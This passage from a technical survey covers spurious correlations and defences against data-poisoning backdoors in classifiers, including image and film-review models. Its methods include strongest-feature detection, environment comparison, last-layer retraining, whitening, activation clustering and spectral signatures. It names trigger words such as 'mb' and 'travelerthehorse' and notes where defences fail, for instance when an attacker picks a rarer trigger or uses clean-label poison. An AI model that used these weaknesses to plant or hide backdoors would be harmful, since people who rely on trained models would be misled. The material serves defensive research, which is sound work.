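Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption tied to what makes an attack succeed, namely that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. To define strength, they treat a feature φ as a yes-or-no property of an input. Let *g*_φ(*k*) be the model's average margin on held-out examples with the feature when exactly *k* training examples have it. The margin is the score of the labelled class minus the highest score of any other class. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more example:

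*s*_φ(*k*) = *g*_φ(*k* + 1) − *g*_φ(*k*).

The assumption is that if *p* training examples carry the trigger, the trigger is stronger than any other feature found in *p* examples. Strength is measured at *k* = α*p*, where α is the share of the data used to train each model, normally one half. The argument for the assumption is that a model trained without poisoned examples does badly at predicting the attacker's labels for triggered examples, while a model trained on all *p* does well, so the margin must rise steeply somewhere between zero and *p*.

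The algorithm looks for the strongest feature without knowing what it is. For each attack, it first trains 100,000 small networks on random halves of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For every example, it then fits a linear formula that predicts the example's margin from which other examples were in the training half. The network learns the same trigger from every poisoned example, so these examples should raise one another's margins. The algorithm searches for groups of examples that raise one another's margins the most, scores each example by how often it appears in such groups, and deletes the top 10% before final training.

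Across eight attacks, the defence raised accuracy on triggered images from between 11% and 76% to between 83% and 85%, and lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 points. A rival defence, based on the assumption that poisoned examples do not help clean accuracy, lowered clean accuracy by less than one point and did about as well on most of the attacks. But on one clean-label attack it raised accuracy on triggered images only to 71%, which is expected given the weakness of its assumption.

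The new assumption failed at first in one dirty-label attack, where 5% of the images were poisoned. Training on half the data already included enough poisoned images to teach the model the trigger fully, so adding one more made no difference and the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Training on 30% of the data fixed this. The argument for the assumption guarantees that the trigger's effect rises steeply at some number of poisoned images, but the algorithm measures the rise at only one number, which may be the wrong one. Khaddaj and colleagues could diagnose the failure because they knew which images were poisoned, which a defender would not know.

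The proposal would also flag any legitimate feature that is rare and that the model learns quickly from each new example. Khaddaj and colleagues mention a rare dog breed, where adding one picture rapidly improves accuracy on the rest of the breed. If the dataset has about as many pictures of such a breed as poisoned pictures, the breed competes with the trigger to be the strongest feature. If the dataset contains no backdoor, some natural feature is the strongest, and the algorithm still deletes 10% of the examples.

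In Waterbirds, removing the examples that share the strongest feature would probably remove the 56 waterbirds on land. A network that relies on backgrounds misclassifies many of them, so each further example should noticeably improve its predictions on the others. Yet these images provide most of the evidence that the background is spurious. The background itself would probably not be flagged, because thousands of images share it and one more hardly changes the predictions. Khaddaj and colleagues give "sky" and "grass" as examples of weak features. Their focus on strong features has some justification, since a natural feature stronger than the trigger would itself make a more effective trigger. That is a reason to worry about the feature, but not to delete it if the task depends on it.

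### Comparing environments

Comparing environments can show which signal is spurious when a single body of data cannot. Suppose the labels +1 and −1 are equally common, and a classifier can use two features, each of which is also +1 or −1. The task-relevant feature *c* agrees with the label 75% of the time in every environment. The spurious feature *s* agrees with it 90% of the time in environment A and 70% in environment B, which are equally large. Given the label, *c* and *s* are independent.

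| Feature | Agreement in A | Agreement in B | Pooled | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-relevant *c* | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| Spurious *s* | 90% | 70% | 80% | 20 points |
| Spurious *s*, if its link never varies | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 |

In the pooled data, *s* looks like the better feature. The most accurate classifier follows *s* whenever *s* and *c* disagree, so it ignores *c* and gets 80% right. If we later use it on data where *s* agrees with the label only 10% of the time, it gets 10% right, while a classifier using *c* would still get 75%.

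Comparing A with B identifies *s* as the spurious signal, because the reliability of *s* changes and that of *c* does not. With 100 examples from each environment, the 20-point difference is about 3.7 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. If *s* agreed with the label 81% of the time in A and 79% in B, the same confidence would require more than 10,000 examples from each. If it agreed 80% of the time in both, the two environments would have the same distribution of features and labels, and no number of examples would show a difference. In that case, a learner told that one of the features is spurious would, if anything, drop *c*, because it is less accurate.

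Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, turn this comparison into a general criterion. Let *V* be a set of directions in the representation, and *x*_V the part of the input along them. Their invariance gap is

*I*(*V*) = max over pairs of environments *e*, *e*′ of E[KL(P_e(*y* | *x*_V) ‖ P_e′(*y* | *x*_V))],

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another. The gap is zero if the chosen part of the input predicts the label in the same way everywhere. In the example it is 0 for *c* and about 0.15 for *s*, and it drops to 0 for *s* too if *s* agrees with the label 80% of the time in both environments.

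This criterion compares how the label depends on the feature, whereas the definition of Barsbey and colleagues compares how the feature depends on the label. The two can disagree when the class proportions differ between environments. If 90% of the labels in B were positive, 96% of the examples there with *c* = +1 would have a positive label, compared with 75% in A. The invariance gap would then count against *c*, even though *c* agrees with the label as often as before within each class. Anyone using the criterion has to check that the environments contain the classes in similar proportions, or correct for the difference.

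Zhou and colleagues then ask how many environments this takes. They assume Gaussian features in *d* dimensions, of which *k* are task-relevant and determine the label *y* up to noise. In environment *e*, the spurious part is μ_e*y* plus noise, so the vector μ_e gives how strongly each spurious dimension follows the label. Apart from exceptional coincidences, the task-relevant directions are the only set of *k* directions with zero gap if the differences μ_e − μ_e′ between environments span all *d* − *k* spurious dimensions, which is the full-rank condition. Any other set of *k* directions contains some spurious component, and under this condition that component's relationship to the label differs between at least two environments.

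The condition requires at least *d* − *k* + 1 environments, because *m* environments give at most *m* − 1 independent differences. Two are enough for the example, which has one spurious feature. A hidden layer with 2,048 dimensions, of which 20 are task-relevant, would require 2,029. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so fewer environments can be enough if the spurious signals occupy only a few dimensions. If μ_e is the same in every environment, however, all the environments have the same distribution, and every choice of directions has zero gap. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the task-relevant directions then cannot be identified at any sample size.

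Fewer environments can be enough if they differ more drastically. In *Beyond identifiability*, Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026) study *d* hidden variables that influence one another linearly and are observed only as linear mixtures. In each environment, an intervention cuts several variables off from their usual causes, and the learner does not know which ones. The paper proves that a number of environments proportional to log *d* is enough. For every pair of variables, one environment must intervene on the first and not the second, and another must do the reverse. There must also be data without interventions, and the noise in the variables must change by different ratios between two conditions. By a standard counting argument, 13 interventions can meet the pairwise requirement for 1,000 variables. Laboratory experiments that switch off several genes at once come close to such a design, but image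 and text collections from different sources rarely do.

Even an identifiable signal can be hard to find. In Zhou and colleagues' model, the number of examples needed per environment grows with *k*(*d* − *k*)/(*m*γ²), where γ measures how much the spurious link varies between environments. Halving γ quadruples the number. They also construct cases in which exhaustive search finds the task-relevant direction from a moderate amount of data but no fast algorithm can, if a related search problem is as hard as they assume. In simulations with 4 task-relevant features among 20, trying every four-feature subset needed up to 27 times fewer examples than the best fast method. Exhaustive search is feasible with the 4,845 subsets in that simulation, but not with a hidden layer that has thousands of dimensions.

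In their simulations, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of task-relevant features found from 20% to 100%, which agrees with the theory. The evidence from standard image datasets is weaker. On coloured handwritten digits, they compared ordinary training with invariant risk minimization, which seeks a representation on which one classifier is optimal in every environment. When colour had the same link to the label in all environments, worst-group accuracy was 54% for ordinary training and 61% for the invariant method. When the link varied strongly, the figures were 76% and 84%. Variation helped both methods about equally. The invariant method did better even when the link did not vary, so much of its advantage must come from something other than comparing environments.

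A defender against backdoors can identify a trigger by comparing environments only if the trigger occurs in at least two of them and correlates differently with the label in each. Suppose an attacker has poisoned one of two collections of film reviews, using "mb" as the trigger. If "mb" never appears in the other collection, the defender has no second correlation to compare, and "mb" is just one of many words that occur in only one collection. The comparison works if some honest writers in the other collection also use "mb", but an attacker can prevent this by choosing a rarer word.

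### Labels for the spurious feature

Group labels record the spurious feature of each example, such as the background in each bird image. Because a person has named that feature as spurious, the developer knows which signal is unwanted. The developer can also use the labels to create environments, by selecting subsets in which bird and background occur together more or less often, or to select balanced data for retraining.

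Zhou and colleagues compared three methods on Waterbirds with a strong and constant link between bird and background. Worst-group accuracy was 68% for ordinary training, 74% for invariant risk minimization, and 79% for a method that uses group labels to minimize the error on the worst-served group. Group labels help only if some birds appear against the atypical background, because otherwise the background label would repeat the bird label. For a backdoor, group labels would identify the examples that contain the trigger, and a defender who had those labels could delete the examples.

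### Two views of one input

Pairs of inputs that share the task-relevant signal but differ in the unwanted one give more direct evidence. For example, one could photograph the same bird in two places or edit the background of a single photo. In self-supervised learning, which trains networks without labels, developers create such pairs automatically by cropping an image or changing its colours.

In *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) prove what such pairs can achieve. They write the original as *x* = *f*(*c*, *s*) and the altered version as *x̃* = *f*(*c*, *s̃*). The content *c* is whatever stays the same, and the style *s* is whatever may change. One of their theorems concerns an encoder *g* that minimises

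E‖*g*(*x*) − *g*(*x̃*)‖² − *H*(*g*(*x*)),

where *H* is the entropy, a measure of how spread out the representations are. The first term penalises any dependence on style, since style differs within a pair. The second rewards keeping as much information as possible, and content is the only information that the first term leaves unpenalised. The resulting representation is an invertible function of *c*, so it contains all of the content and none of the style beyond what the content itself reveals.

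For the theorem to hold, the function *f* must be smooth and invertible, every combination of content and style must be possible, each style variable must have some chance of changing, and the developer must know how many dimensions the content has. Style may depend on content, so pairs can separate bird from background, the spurious feature, even if waterbirds mostly appear on water. But every combination must still occur at least occasionally.

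In a simulation by von Kügelgen and colleagues, the learned representation explained all the variation in content and 7% of the variation in style when the two were independent. When style depended on content, it explained 99% of the variation in content and 80% of the variation in style. The encoder still discarded style, but style could be predicted from content. A probe that can still read the background after separation therefore doesn't prove that the background signal remains.

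The main weakness is that the method treats whatever the alterations leave unchanged as "content". Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested this on rendered images of seven kinds of object in front of coloured backgrounds. When the two views differed only by large crops, the representation captured the background colour perfectly, but a linear classifier could identify the object only 28% of the time. Cropping does not change the background colour, so the encoder kept it as content. When they added colour distortion, the classifier's accuracy rose to 97% and the representation retained almost no information about the background colour. By choosing the alterations, the developer decides which signal counts as unwanted. For a backdoor, the alterations would have to disrupt the trigger, which is difficult to ensure when nobody has seen it.

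Pairs also don't separate the individual signals within the content. *Variance Fingerprints* (Smith, 2026) gives the example of a shape's position in an image. One encoder might record the horizontal and vertical coordinates and another their sum and difference, as in the rotation of two Gaussians. To tell these apart, Smith shifts the position randomly in each view and records how strong the shifts are for each image. Suppose that at strength *r* the horizontal variance is e^*r* and the vertical variance is e^(2*r*). The sum and difference then have a covariance proportional to e^*r* − e^(2*r*), which is zero only at *r* = 0. The true coordinates can be identified because they are never correlated, while the sum and difference are correlated for nearly every image. A defender who only wants to discard style does not need this method, but it is necessary if the unwanted signal is part of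 what the pairs share.

### Domains without pairs

Data often come in several collections, or domains, without matched pairs. Timilsina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* that a learner can still recover both content and style. Each data point is *x* = *g*(*c*, *s*), where *c* is content, *s* is style, and *g* is smooth and invertible. Content has the same distribution in every domain, while the distribution of style differs. The learner fits its own generator to reproduce the data of each domain.

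Recovering the content requires the domains to vary enough that, for every set of content-style combinations that has positive probability and restricts style as well as content, at least two domains assign the set different probabilities. Recovering the style also requires that a small change in content and a small change in style move the data in perpendicular directions, the condition that gives the paper its title. Content and style may still be statistically dependent. If the directions are only approximately perpendicular, the theorem still guarantees that the content can be recovered, but the learned style can contain traces of it.

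Perpendicularity is plausible for Waterbirds because the bird and background occupy different pixels, and changes to separate sets of pixels are at right angles to each other. It fails where a change in the bird's outline covers or uncovers background. The condition on the domains is harder to meet. Dividing the training images by water and land backgrounds does not meet it, because the water images contain mostly waterbirds and the land images mostly landbirds, so the content differs too. Meeting it would require collections with the same mixture of birds but different mixtures of backgrounds.

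Even then, the theorem identifies two blocks of information but does not determine which one a task needs. Timilsina and colleagues ran an experiment on collections of dog, cat and wild animal faces. Pose was common to all three collections, so it became the content, and breed became the style. A breed classifier would need to keep the style block.

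## Whether models learn task-relevant features alongside spurious ones

Ignoring an unwanted signal helps only if the network has also learned task-relevant features (premise 2 of the argument for separation). This is seldom in doubt for backdoored models, which classify ordinary inputs nearly as well as clean models do. Those inputs contain no trigger, so the backdoored model must be using other features. The answer is less clear for natural spurious correlations. A network that misclassifies waterbirds on land may never have learned what a waterbird looks like, or it may have learned this but given the background more weight.

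### Refitting the last layer

The final layer of a classifier computes a weighted sum of the features in the layer before it. Changing only those weights can therefore show whether the features were good enough all along. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed a method for doing this, called deep feature reweighting:

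1. Train the whole network in the usual way on the original data, spurious correlation included.
2. Discard the final layer and freeze the rest, so that each input *x* always gives the same feature vector *h*.
3. Take a small set of held-out examples with group labels. Keep all of the smallest group and sample equally many from each of the others.
4. Fit a new final layer to this balanced set by logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a class as 1/(1 + e^(−(*w*·*h* + *b*))). A penalty on the absolute size of the weights *w* sets many of them to zero.
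5. Repeat the sampling and fitting ten times and average the weights.

In the balanced set, the background no longer predicts the bird, so relying on it does not help the new layer classify birds. Kirichenko and colleagues tried the method on Waterbirds, CelebA (photographs of celebrities), MultiNLI (sentence pairs that may contradict each other), and CivilComments (online comments that may be toxic).

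| Dataset | Spurious feature | Worst-group accuracy, before → after | Average accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| CelebA (blond or not) | Gender | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | Negation words | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| CivilComments | Mentions of demographic groups | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

The averages weight each group by its share of the training data, where the spurious feature is useful, so some drop in the averages is expected. The worst-group results were close to those of group DRO, which trains the entire network to minimise the error on the group with the highest error and needs a group label for every training example. Group DRO's worst-group scores on the four datasets were 91.4%, 88.9%, 77.7% and 69.9%.

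Kirichenko and colleagues concluded that ordinary training produces adequate features and that the problem is how the last layer weights them. They supported this by testing networks on birds against a plain grey background. A network trained with the usual 95% correlation between bird and background had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary images and 93.7% on grey ones. A network that had seen no birds on the wrong background scored 38.4% and 94%. Training on grey images alone gave 95.5%, only slightly better. A network's score for a class was also close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, so the two signals contributed almost independently to the output.

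*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) applied the same refitting to networks trained by group DRO. On Waterbirds, group DRO scored 90.6% before refitting and ordinary training scored 68.8%. After refitting, group DRO scored 90.0% and ordinary training 91.1%. Most of group DRO's advantage was therefore in the last layer, and its features were no better than those from ordinary training.

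### Features that were there before training

All the networks in the table had been pretrained on other data. Izmailov and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet but not on Waterbirds, fitted only a last layer to balanced bird images, and got a worst-group accuracy of 88.2%. Training the whole network on Waterbirds first raised this to 92.9%. A larger network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet got 94.0% without the Waterbirds training and 94.3% with it. That version of ImageNet has many of the Waterbirds species among its classes, so the network had already learned to recognise the birds without the planted correlation.

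When Izmailov and colleagues started from random weights instead of pretrained ones, refitting gave poor results on Waterbirds and on a satellite-image dataset, although the gap between the two starting points was much smaller on CelebA. Waterbirds is therefore poor evidence that a network learns task-relevant features from data that also contains a spurious feature. Premise 2 still holds for a developer who starts from a pretrained model.

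Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from scratch on images made of two halves. The top half shows a handwritten 0 or 1, which is spurious and easy to learn. The bottom half determines the label and shows a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck, depending on the version. When the top half always agreed with the label in training, the network used only that half and got 0% accuracy on the worst group. A new last layer could still classify the bottom half well in the two easier versions.

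Some of that success doesn't depend on learning about the bottom half. As a control, the researchers trained a network only on the top digits and then fitted a last layer to the full images. Its accuracy was 92.5% on 7 or 9, 92.1% on coat or dress and 61.4% on car or truck, because features learned for one set of shapes also respond to others. When the top digit agreed with the label in 95% or 99% of training images, networks trained on the full images learned better features than the control in every version. When it always agreed, their features were clearly better only for 7 or 9, where accuracy was 99%. A few conflicting images seem to matter a great deal, because without them a network that has learned the easy feature makes no errors that the harder one could correct.

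### Why a new last layer helps

In *Saving a Split for Last-layer Retraining can Improve Group Robustness* (2023), LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar found that refitting the last layer can help even without group labels, and that balancing the classes sometimes accounts for a significant gain. This suggested that refitting might itself favour task-relevant features, whatever data is used. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025), Hill, LaBonte and colleagues tested an explanation of this kind and rejected it.

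Their hypothesis had two parts. The first was neural collapse, in which the features of all training examples in a class shrink towards the class average late in training. The largest groups dominate these averages, so a last layer trained on the collapsed features would be biased, whereas the features of held-out examples would not have collapsed. The second was that logistic regression fitted by gradient descent approaches the max-margin classifier, which places the boundary between classes as far as possible from the nearest examples. Under some conditions, this classifier also has the best worst-group accuracy.

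To measure collapse, Hill and colleagues computed

NC₁ = tr(Σ_within Σ_between⁺)/*K*,

where *K* is the number of classes, Σ_within is the covariance of features around their class averages, Σ_between is the covariance of those averages and ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse. Complete collapse makes this zero. On the four datasets in the table it dropped in the first few passes through the data and then stayed roughly constant, even when training lasted more than three times as long as usual. The max-margin part fared no better. After ten times the usual number of steps, the refitted layer had still not converged to the max-margin classifier. The correlation between a group's smallest margin and its test accuracy was at most 0.53, and it was close to zero or slightly negative on CivilComments.

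The experiments supported one explanation for why refitting helps, which is the balance of the held-out data. Hill and colleagues varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the training and held-out sets, with the amount of data fixed. They compared refitting with ordinary training on both sets combined. Refitting improved worst-group accuracy substantially only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and reduced it when the held-out set was less balanced. A refitted network did about as well as a network trained entirely on data with the held-out set's ratio. The correlation between the two networks' performance was above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments, and averaged 0.74 on CelebA and 0.80 on MultiNLI.

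This also explains the gains from refitting without group labels. On Waterbirds, LaBonte and colleagues refitted on validation images, which are better balanced than the training images. On CelebA and CivilComments, they started from networks that a poor class-balancing method had made worse, so refitting had more room to improve them. When Hill and colleagues used held-out data with the same imbalance as the training data and no class balancing, refitting brought no clear gain on any of the four datasets.

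*Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (Qiu et al., 2023) introduces another method, which balances the groups indirectly. It weights each held-out example in proportion to e^(−γ*p̂*), where *p̂* is the probability that the original model assigns to the correct class. With γ = 4, an example with *p̂* = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one with *p̂* = 0.9. Waterbirds on land are among the images the model gets wrong most often, so the method gives them more weight without needing group labels.

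None of this refutes premise 2. Balanced data explain why the new weights are better than the old ones, but a linear layer can't recover information that the frozen features lack. If the layer classifies all four groups well, the features must contain enough information about the bird. Hill and colleagues agree, and add that there is still no substantial theory of why models would learn both kinds of feature in ordinary training.

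The result undermines a stronger reading of premise 2, in which the network keeps bird and background in separate features and refitting selects the right ones. The new layer learns what to ignore from the balanced set, which is only available if premise 1 holds. Successful refitting also doesn't show that any individual feature is free of the background. If one feature equals bird plus background and another equals bird minus background, their sum depends only on the bird, and logistic regression on balanced data would move towards that sum.

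### Features that respond to both signals

In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) looked at individual neurons after refitting the last layer. They used photographs of skin lesions in which nearly half of the benign cases, but none of the malignant ones, had coloured patches stuck to the skin. To build a balanced set, they pasted patches onto malignant images. Refitting raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8% but lowered it on benign lesions without a patch from 94.3% to 77.7%.

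Refitting set 96% of the last-layer weights to zero. Heat maps of where neurons responded suggested that some discarded neurons were activated mainly by patches or image borders, and some retained ones only by the lesion. Other retained neurons responded to the lesion when it appeared alone but to the patch when there was one. This evidence comes from a few examples, and Le and colleagues concede that such maps may be inaccurate.

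The accuracy figures also suggest that the refitted network used the patches. It recognised 98.6% of malignant lesions with a pasted patch, compared with 85.8% of those without. If it had ignored patches, the two figures should have been similar. The network may have learned that a pasted patch, which probably looks different from a real one, is a sign of malignancy.

In convolutional networks such as ResNet-50, one source of mixing is the step just before the final layer. Each feature starts as a map *A*ⱼ of responses at different positions *p* in the image, and average pooling reduces it to a single number,

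*h*ⱼ = (1/*P*) Σₚ *A*ⱼ(*p*),

where *P* is the number of positions. Chew and Wang, who traced entanglement to this step, applied their Core Effect Percentage to the maps themselves. On images that join a digit to an object, whole maps scored around 50%, meaning that digit and object affected them about equally. Single positions within a map mostly scored near 0% or 100%.

A last layer can separate the signals after averaging if the maps mix them in different proportions, as with "bird plus background" and "bird minus background". If every pooled feature were the same mixture of object and digit, no weights could isolate the object. Real features seem to lie between these cases, since refitting the last layer raised the output's score only part of the way.

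Chew and Wang replaced the average with a learned weighted sum, Σₚ *a*ⱼ(*p*)*A*ⱼ(*p*). A small attention module computes the weights *a* separately for each image, because objects are not always in the same place. The output's score rose to 95.2%, and extra capacity alone doesn't explain the increase. Adding another layer after the average gave 83.0%, and retraining the last convolutional layer, which has more adjustable parameters than the attention module, gave 85.7%. When they trained the module to predict the digit instead, the score fell to 6.1%, so the same frozen maps could be used for either task.

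The gains in accuracy were smaller. On six datasets, with networks trained from random weights, attention beat last-layer refitting by 1.2 to 4.0 points on images where the spurious correlation did not hold. On Waterbirds, attention reached 74.6% and refitting 73.3%. On coloured digits, where shape and colour occupy the same pixels, attention did no better than refitting.

Averaging also does less harm in some networks than these results might suggest. The ResNet-50 features that Darbinyan and colleagues split into bird, background and remainder had already been averaged. Yet their linear split, followed by a selection of the main directions in the bird part, came within about a point of a classifier trained on balanced data. To find the split, Darbinyan and colleagues trained a linear encoder and decoder to minimise

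CE(*ŷ*, *y*) + CE(*b̂*, *b*) + 10‖*ĥ* − *h*‖ + 50·HSIC(*h*_bird, *h*_back).

The first term is the error in predicting bird type *y* from the bird part, and the second is the error in predicting background *b* from the background part. The third is the error in reconstructing the original features, and the last measures the statistical dependence between the two parts.

Networks differ in how well their individual neurons separate the signals. Discarding the neurons that responded most to the background helped with ResNet-50 and RegNetY, but not with DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels. Randomly rotating the features removed the benefit for ResNet-50, as expected if its neurons were partly specialised. Rotation made much less difference in DINOv2 because its neurons already mixed the signals. The linear split also improved worst-group accuracy in DINOv2, so the signals were separable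 along directions, though not by neuron.

### Whitening

A linear classifier trained on the split features is also a linear classifier on the original ones, so the split added no new information, but it changed which classifier training arrived at. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) also changes which classifier training arrives at, but without using group labels.

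Logistic regression normally includes a penalty on ‖*w*‖², the squared size of the weights, which favours features with large variance. Suppose that a background feature takes the values ±5 and a bird feature ±1. A margin of 1 requires either a weight of 0.2 on the background feature, which adds 0.04 to ‖*w*‖², or a weight of 1 on the bird feature, which adds 1. The penalty for using the background feature is therefore 25 times smaller, whether or not it predicts the label better.

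Whitening removes this difference. It centres the features, rotates them to the directions along which they vary independently of one another (in the sense of having no correlation), and divides each by its standard deviation. If λₖ is the variance along direction *k* and *v*ₖ is the weight on the whitened feature, the original penalty equals

Σₖ *v*ₖ²/λₖ,

so directions with large variance are cheap. Fitting the classifier after whitening replaces this with Σₖ *v*ₖ², which treats all directions alike. Standardising each neuron separately is not enough, because neurons that are correlated with each other still add up to directions of large variance.

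On Waterbirds, whitening raised the worst-group accuracy of an ordinary linear probe by 13.5 points compared with no preprocessing, and by 23.6 points compared with standardising. It also helped on CelebA, but made no significant difference on MultiNLI. On all three datasets, the resulting classifier relied less on directions of large variance. Those directions apparently did not cause the harm on MultiNLI, and Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not be a simple feature in this sense.

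A theorem in the same paper shows what whitening can and can't correct. It concerns simulated data in which the task-relevant feature is the label (±1) plus noise of variance σ². The spurious feature is a second variable, which agrees with the label 90% of the time, plus equally strong noise, all multiplied by a scale γ. There are also many dimensions of pure noise. As the data grow, with more noise dimensions than examples, the whitened classifier's weights on the two features approach those of a least-squares fit:

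*w*_task = (1 + σ² − ρ²)/((1 + σ²)² − ρ²), γ*w*_spurious = ρσ²/((1 + σ²)² − ρ²),

with ρ = 0.8 for 90% agreement. The scale γ has dropped out of the spurious feature's contribution. At σ² = 0.01 the two values are 0.97 and 0.02, so the classifier nearly ignores the spurious feature. At σ² = 1 they are 0.40 and 0.24.

In this model, the spurious feature is always less predictive than the task-relevant one. If instead the spurious feature agrees with the label 80% of the time and the task-relevant one 75%, as in the pooled example with two environments, least squares gives them weights of about 0.49 and 0.35. Whitening helps when the classifier overuses a feature because of its variance, but not when the feature is the better predictor in the training data. Whitening also requires good estimates of the variances. When there are about as many dimensions as examples, some estimated variances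 are close to zero and dividing by them inflates noise, so Holstege and colleagues adjust the estimates before whitening.

Adding whitening to deep feature reweighting further improved results on Waterbirds, where the smallest group in the validation set used had only 13 images. It made no significant difference on CelebA or MultiNLI.

### When the features themselves must change

Reweighting is enough when two conditions hold. The first is that a linear classifier on the frozen features can perform about as well on every group as a network trained entirely on balanced data. The second is that balanced examples or a justified assumption about variance can guide the weights. Strong pretrained models often meet the first condition. Among the 78 networks that Izmailov and colleagues trained on Waterbirds, those with higher ordinary accuracy tended to have higher worst-group accuracy after refitting.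 The same was true on CelebA and the satellite images, but not on a set of chest X-rays.

Reweighting falls short for texture and shape. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify objects by texture. On images where the two conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, Kirichenko and colleagues report that a standard ResNet-50 classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Refitting its last layer on images without their usual texture raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on such images gave 81.4%. The features must also change if the network never learned the harder signal, as with cars and trucks when the digit always agreed with the label. For the satellite images, which look little like ImageNet photographs, training on the task itself improved the features of every model tested, but even the best model reached only 50.6% accuracy on its worst region.

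Changes to ordinary training, such as a larger learning rate, can improve the features a model learns. Barsbey and colleagues trained networks on pairs of digits in which the brighter digit was spurious and agreed with the label in 97.5% of training images. Larger learning rates, meaning larger steps during training, raised accuracy on data without the correlation. They also made neurons in the second-to-last layer more selective for the correct class and moved the classes further apart in that layer. Barsbey and colleagues trace the effect to training images in which the brighter digit conflicts with the label, which a network with a large learning rate misclassifies with high confidence. This remedy therefore depends on having conflicting examples during the original training, whereas last-layer refitting can use examples collected later.

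## Finding backdoor features by clustering and by early learning

A defender who doesn't have the trigger needs some trace that it leaves (premise 3 of the argument for separation). Most defences have looked for either a separate cluster of triggered examples in a hidden layer or examples that the network learns unusually early. Either check takes one or a few training runs, far fewer than the search for the strongest feature.

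### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, start from the idea that a poisoned network can give two examples the same label for different reasons. It labels an ordinary bad review "negative" because of the words of blame. It labels a triggered favourable review "negative" because it finds words of praise together with the trigger. The activations should reflect this difference. The method has five steps:

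1. Train the network on the untrusted data.
2. Record the last hidden layer's activations for every training example, and group them by label.
3. Within each label, reduce the activations to about ten dimensions.
4. Split them into two clusters with *k*-means, which assigns each point to the nearer of two centres and moves the centres until the assignments stop changing.
5. Decide whether one of the clusters is poisoned.

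The last step is necessary because *k*-means returns two clusters whether or not the data is poisoned. One clue is cluster size, since clean classes split roughly in half (70 to 30 at worst) and poisoned classes usually split in proportion to the poison. Another is the silhouette score, which measures how much closer points lie to their own cluster than to the other. Clean classes scored at most 0.11 and most poisoned ones 0.15 or more, but two poisoned classes scored only 0.10 and 0.09. The most reliable test was to retrain the network without the suspect cluster and then use it to classify that cluster. If the network assigns more of the examples to some other class than to their labeled class, the cluster counts as poisoned.

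On handwritten digits with 10% of each class poisoned, the method put 99.97% of examples in the right cluster. The same procedure on raw pixels clustered 58.6% correctly, so the separation came from the network. For film reviews, Chen and colleagues added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelled them negative. The method split the negative class into clusters of 4,798 and 479 reviews, and all the reviews with the signature were in the smaller cluster. The method also worked when they merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class, even though *k*-means could have split that class by digit instead.

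All of these attacks were dirty-label, and the retraining test depends on that. A network retrained without a cluster of clean-label poison would probably still assign those examples their labeled class, so the test would classify the cluster as clean. Silhouette scores also fail on backdoors that nobody planted. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found such backdoors in ordinary image models, and many sets of clean images scored higher than sets that included triggered ones.

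### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for a single direction along which the poisoned examples stand out. For each label, their algorithm does the following:

1. Average the hidden representations *h*ᵢ of all examples with that label, and subtract the average *h̄* from each.
2. Find the top singular vector *v*, the direction of length one along which the centred representations have the largest sum of squared projections.
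3. Give each example the outlier score τᵢ = ((*h*ᵢ − *h̄*)·*v*)².
4. Remove the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the defender thinks could be poisoned.

The defender then retrains the network from scratch on what remains.

Suppose ten reviews are labelled "negative" and the hidden layer has two dimensions. Four clean reviews lie at (1, 0), four at (−1, 0), and two triggered ones at (0, 5). The average is (0, 1), so centring moves the clean reviews to (1, −1) and (−1, −1) and the triggered ones to (0, 4). The squared projections add up to 8 along the first axis and 40 along the second, so *v* = (0, 1). Each clean review scores 1 and each triggered one scores 16. A defender who allows for two poisoned reviews removes three, which are both triggered ones and one clean one.

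If the triggered reviews are closer, at (0, 2), the sums become 8 and 6.4, so *v* switches to (1, 0). The clean reviews still score 1, but the triggered ones score 0, so the algorithm removes three clean reviews and keeps all the triggered ones. The second coordinate still separates the two groups perfectly, but the algorithm ignores it because the data now vary more along the first. In this example, the switch happens when the distance between the groups falls below √5, or about 2.24.

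Tran and colleagues prove a general condition of this kind. Let a share ε of the examples with a given label be poisoned, and let the variance within each group be at most σ² in every direction. If the averages of the two groups satisfy

‖μ_clean − μ_poison‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

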